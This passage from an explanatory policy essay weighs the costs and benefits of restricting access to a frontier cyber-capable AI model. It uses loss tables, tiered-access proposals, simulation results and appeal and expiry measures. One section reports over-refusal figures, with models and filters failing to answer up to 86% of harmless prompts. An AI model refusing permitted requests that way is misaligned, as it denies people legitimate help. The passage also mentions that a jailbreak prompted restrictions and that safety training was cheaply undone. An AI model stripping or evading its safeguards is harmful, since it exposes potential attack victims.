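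A strict limit on losses, however, lets a small group block protection for everyone else. At $4 million per attack, preventing $90 million of harm means stopping 22 or 23 attacks on large companies. If the developer abandons the delay to save each security worker $600, each of those companies loses far more. An assessor who limits the losses from a restriction should also consider the losses from having no restriction.

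Compensation can protect a small group without giving it a veto. If the delay prevents 5% of the harm, or $150 million, the people it protects could cover everyone else's $90 million loss and still be $60 million better off. In practice they won't, because a company doesn't know when the delay has spared it an attack, so the developer or the government would have to pay instead. The payment would shift the loss to them rather than remove it. Cash or a free licence for the best available substitute would help sooner than free credits for the withheld model, which would be useless until the delay ended.

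### Attacks that excluded defenders would have stopped

The $600 covers a security worker's loss, but her clients also lose protection. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that strict access limits can create an "offensive overhang", in which leading states and a few large projects advance quickly while defenders lack the latest capabilities.

Suppose the delay prevents 4% of the harm, and one in every 500 excluded workers would have used the model to stop an attack on a small firm that quarter. Without the model, those workers fail to stop 100 attacks, which do $80 million of harm at $800,000 each.

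| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Harm the delay prevents | $120 million |
| Losses to ordinary users and security workers | −$90 million |
| Result without the missed attacks | +$30 million |
| Attacks that excluded defenders would have stopped | −$80 million |
| Result with the missed attacks | −$50 million |

The delay now does more harm than good, and it would have to prevent about 5.7% of the harm to break even. Its harms and benefits are equal at about 38 missed attacks, or one for every 1,300 excluded workers. Nobody has measured the actual number of missed attacks, but researchers could estimate it by comparing break-ins among the clients of similar security firms with and without vetted access.

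The assessor has to avoid counting the same protection twice. If clients would have paid the worker an extra $100 a month for better security, part of her $200 already reflects the value of stopping attacks. The assessor should also count only the attacks she could not have stopped with another model.

The $12 billion estimate is for attacks on large companies, while the excluded workers in this example protect small ones. A delay could therefore shift harm to small firms even if its total benefits exceed its total costs.

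### Does restriction do more harm than good?

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that access restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. It cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the leading ones, so a restriction has little time to work. It also notes that while officials were tightening control over models, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

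A cut of that size could matter more than the delay, since it comes to $175 million a quarter, nearly twice the delay's cost in the example. But the Stimson Center does not show that restricting Mythos caused the cut, or that the money would otherwise have gone to repairs. A developer can also restrict access and support defenders at the same time, as Anthropic did with donations and credits.

The argument about power is stronger. OMB's 2023 guidance notes that licences meant to improve safety can keep new firms out and let established ones charge more. If weaker competition let the developer charge ten million users 50 cents more a month, those users would pay the developer an extra $15 million over the quarter. This transfer would not change the total, so it would appear only in the table. Political power is harder to measure, and harder to take back once a company or agency has it. The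 Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so its case is mainly against letting such restrictions become permanent.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default. They should restrict one only if evidence makes them reasonably confident that it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce. The commentary stresses that people who have only closed models cannot inspect them fully, adapt them freely or keep their data from the developers. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models alone.

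One of the commentary's premises, that the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages", was reasonable in August 2025 but is now out of date. Since then, models have completed simulated attacks on whole networks, and criminals and state hackers have used AI in real attacks. There is still no evidence of real-world harm from AI-assisted biological attacks.

Demanding confident evidence is also risky when a mistake is permanent. A developer can end a delay that turns out to be mistaken, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Suppose there is a 10% chance that releasing the weights adds $2 billion of harm and a 90% chance that it adds none. The expected harm is $200 million, more than twice the cost of the three-month delay. If the 10% already reflects the weak evidence, an official who discounts it again counts the same doubt twice.

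A standard of evidence is still useful because, without one, officials could restrict a model indefinitely by imagining a 10% chance of disaster. AI Frontiers also suggests that governments could, if necessary, require outside testing before release and a written justification for the decision. A short delay for those tests would produce some of the evidence it calls for.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain argue instead that access should narrow as capability rises. They propose open models for learning, registered access for research and development, and recorded access for vetted organisations at the frontier. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest of the four ratings would decide the tier. They would not publish frontier weights, because users can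 remove the safeguards cheaply. In one study they cite, researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama model with less than $200 of computing.

Independent ratings would address the developer's conflict of interest, and controlled access can be withdrawn later. But none of the four ratings measures what excluded people lose or which substitutes attackers have. A model would get the same tier whether the restriction shut out 50 defenders or 50,000, and could stay in that tier after an equally capable open model appeared. Toh and Jain acknowledge that some developers will publish weights anyway and that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands. They could reduce that concentration by requiring a new rating whenever a close substitute comes out.

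Commey used a simulation to test when each of four policies works best: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The simulation used 2,048 combinations of assumptions, such as how quickly attackers find substitutes and how much opportunistic misuse a release causes.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it came out best |
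|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases. How the result changes with the level of opportunistic misuse is more informative than the shares themselves. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Toh and Jain's approach therefore makes most sense for a model that many casual misusers could exploit, while the case for openness is stronger when the main threat comes from attackers who will soon have a substitute.

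### The people who might be attacked

Potential victims are easy to overlook in these arguments because they are numerous and unorganised. If the delay prevents $90 million of harm and 100 million people are at risk, each gains 90 cents on average. Few people would write to a developer over 90 cents, but a security worker with $600 at stake might, and a company with millions at stake could hire a lobbyist. In 2026, organisations lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter about the June order. Most future victims could not have done the same because they do not yet know they will be victims.

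However, politicians often act on victims' behalf. In June, US officials restricted two models within about a day of hearing about a jailbreak, without publishing an estimate of what users would lose. Ordinary users are also numerous and unorganised, and few will campaign over $6. A company negotiating with its customers will probably find victims the easiest group to leave out, while officials who fear an attack will find it easiest to leave out users.

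Someone who claims to speak for victims may also consider only one side of their interests. Restricting access to a model can protect a clinic from an attacker who would have used it, but can also leave the clinic's security contractor without it. An insurer could represent both interests fairly well, since it pays for successful attacks whatever their cause and has records of them. But insurers do not cover everyone, and people in other countries have little influence over a US decision even when they are the likely targets.

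### Measures that move the costs

A developer or government can often change who bears the cost of a restriction without lifting it.

| Measure | Who benefits most | Who pays | Who may face more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals with deadlines | People refused by mistake | The developer | Third parties, if reviewers admit misusers |
| Free access for small defenders | Small security firms, volunteers and their clients | The developer or taxpayers | Third parties, if thieves steal accounts |
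| Published refusal rates | Specialists whom filters often block | The developer | Third parties, if misusers learn where filters are weak |
| Expiry dates | Everyone who is waiting | Whoever must justify a renewal | Third parties, if the restriction ends too soon |
| Safeguards at later stages of an attack | Users and potential victims | Banks, software makers and suppliers, then their customers | Honest customers, through delays and mistaken blocks |

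An appeals process helps only if the developer faces consequences for missing its deadlines. Suppose vetting wrongly rejects 5,000 security workers, who each lose $200 a month. Deciding their appeals in 3 days instead of 30 would save them about $900,000. If 10,000 people appeal and each review costs $50, the developer would pay $500,000. Without consequences for late decisions, it has little reason to hire enough reviewers. A late decision could trigger temporary access to a lower tier, since automatic full access would be dangerous.

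Free access can change the result of the comparison. If the developer gives it to 40,000 of the 50,000 excluded workers, the group's direct losses fall from $30 million to $6 million, and the harm from missed attacks falls from $80 million to $16 million. The delay then breaks even at about 2.7% instead of 5.7%, before counting any harm from leaks. At $50 a month per person, the free access costs the developer $6 million over the quarter. But price is only one barrier. OMB notes that people often fail to claim benefits because of paperwork or because they have not heard of them, so a volunteer may need help with an application more than a discount.

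Refusal rates can mislead unless developers use the same tests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted every harmless request that went unanswered, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused. Without added safeguards, the model failed to answer 8 of 100 harmless prompts. An instruction that made it more inclined to refuse raised this to 39. With the same instruction, it failed to answer 86% of a different set of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals. A company could choose whichever test makes its filter look best, so an outside body should choose the prompts.

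Published rates should also be updated as people adapt to the restrictions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which studies AI in academic publishing, notes that sophisticated users may adapt to a control while ordinary users continue to be affected by its mistakes. For example, a filter could stop 90% of harmful requests in its first month and 40% in its sixth, with no drop in the number of biologists it wrongly blocks. A rate measured only at launch would not show this change.

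**Expiry dates** limit the cost of a restriction that no longer works. In the example, each month of delay costs users and security workers $30 million. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after two months, a fixed three-month delay wastes the last $30 million. But a date that comes too early can waste the head start. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a chosen defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

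chance = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t)),

where d is how many times a year defenders would complete such a deployment on average, a is the same rate for attackers finding a substitute, and t is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative values, defenders need about five months on average (d = 2.5) and attackers nearly 13 (a = 0.95). A three-month head start then succeeds 42% of the time, and a one-year head start 70%. Even an unlimited one would succeed only 72% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute first. Faster repairs would help more than a longer delay. A restriction could therefore end on a fixed date, or earlier if a substitute appears or most defenders have finished, with any extension depending on new evidence.

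Safeguards at later steps of an attack work whichever model the attacker uses. AI Frontiers lists several: banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can close software flaws, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control dangerous orders. RAND's framework also favours defences at these steps. But these safeguards also create false positives. If a bank's customers make 50 million honest payments a month and it holds one in every 10,000 for a day, it delays 5,000 honest payments a month. Some will be wages or rent, and the people waiting for them may never have used an AI model.
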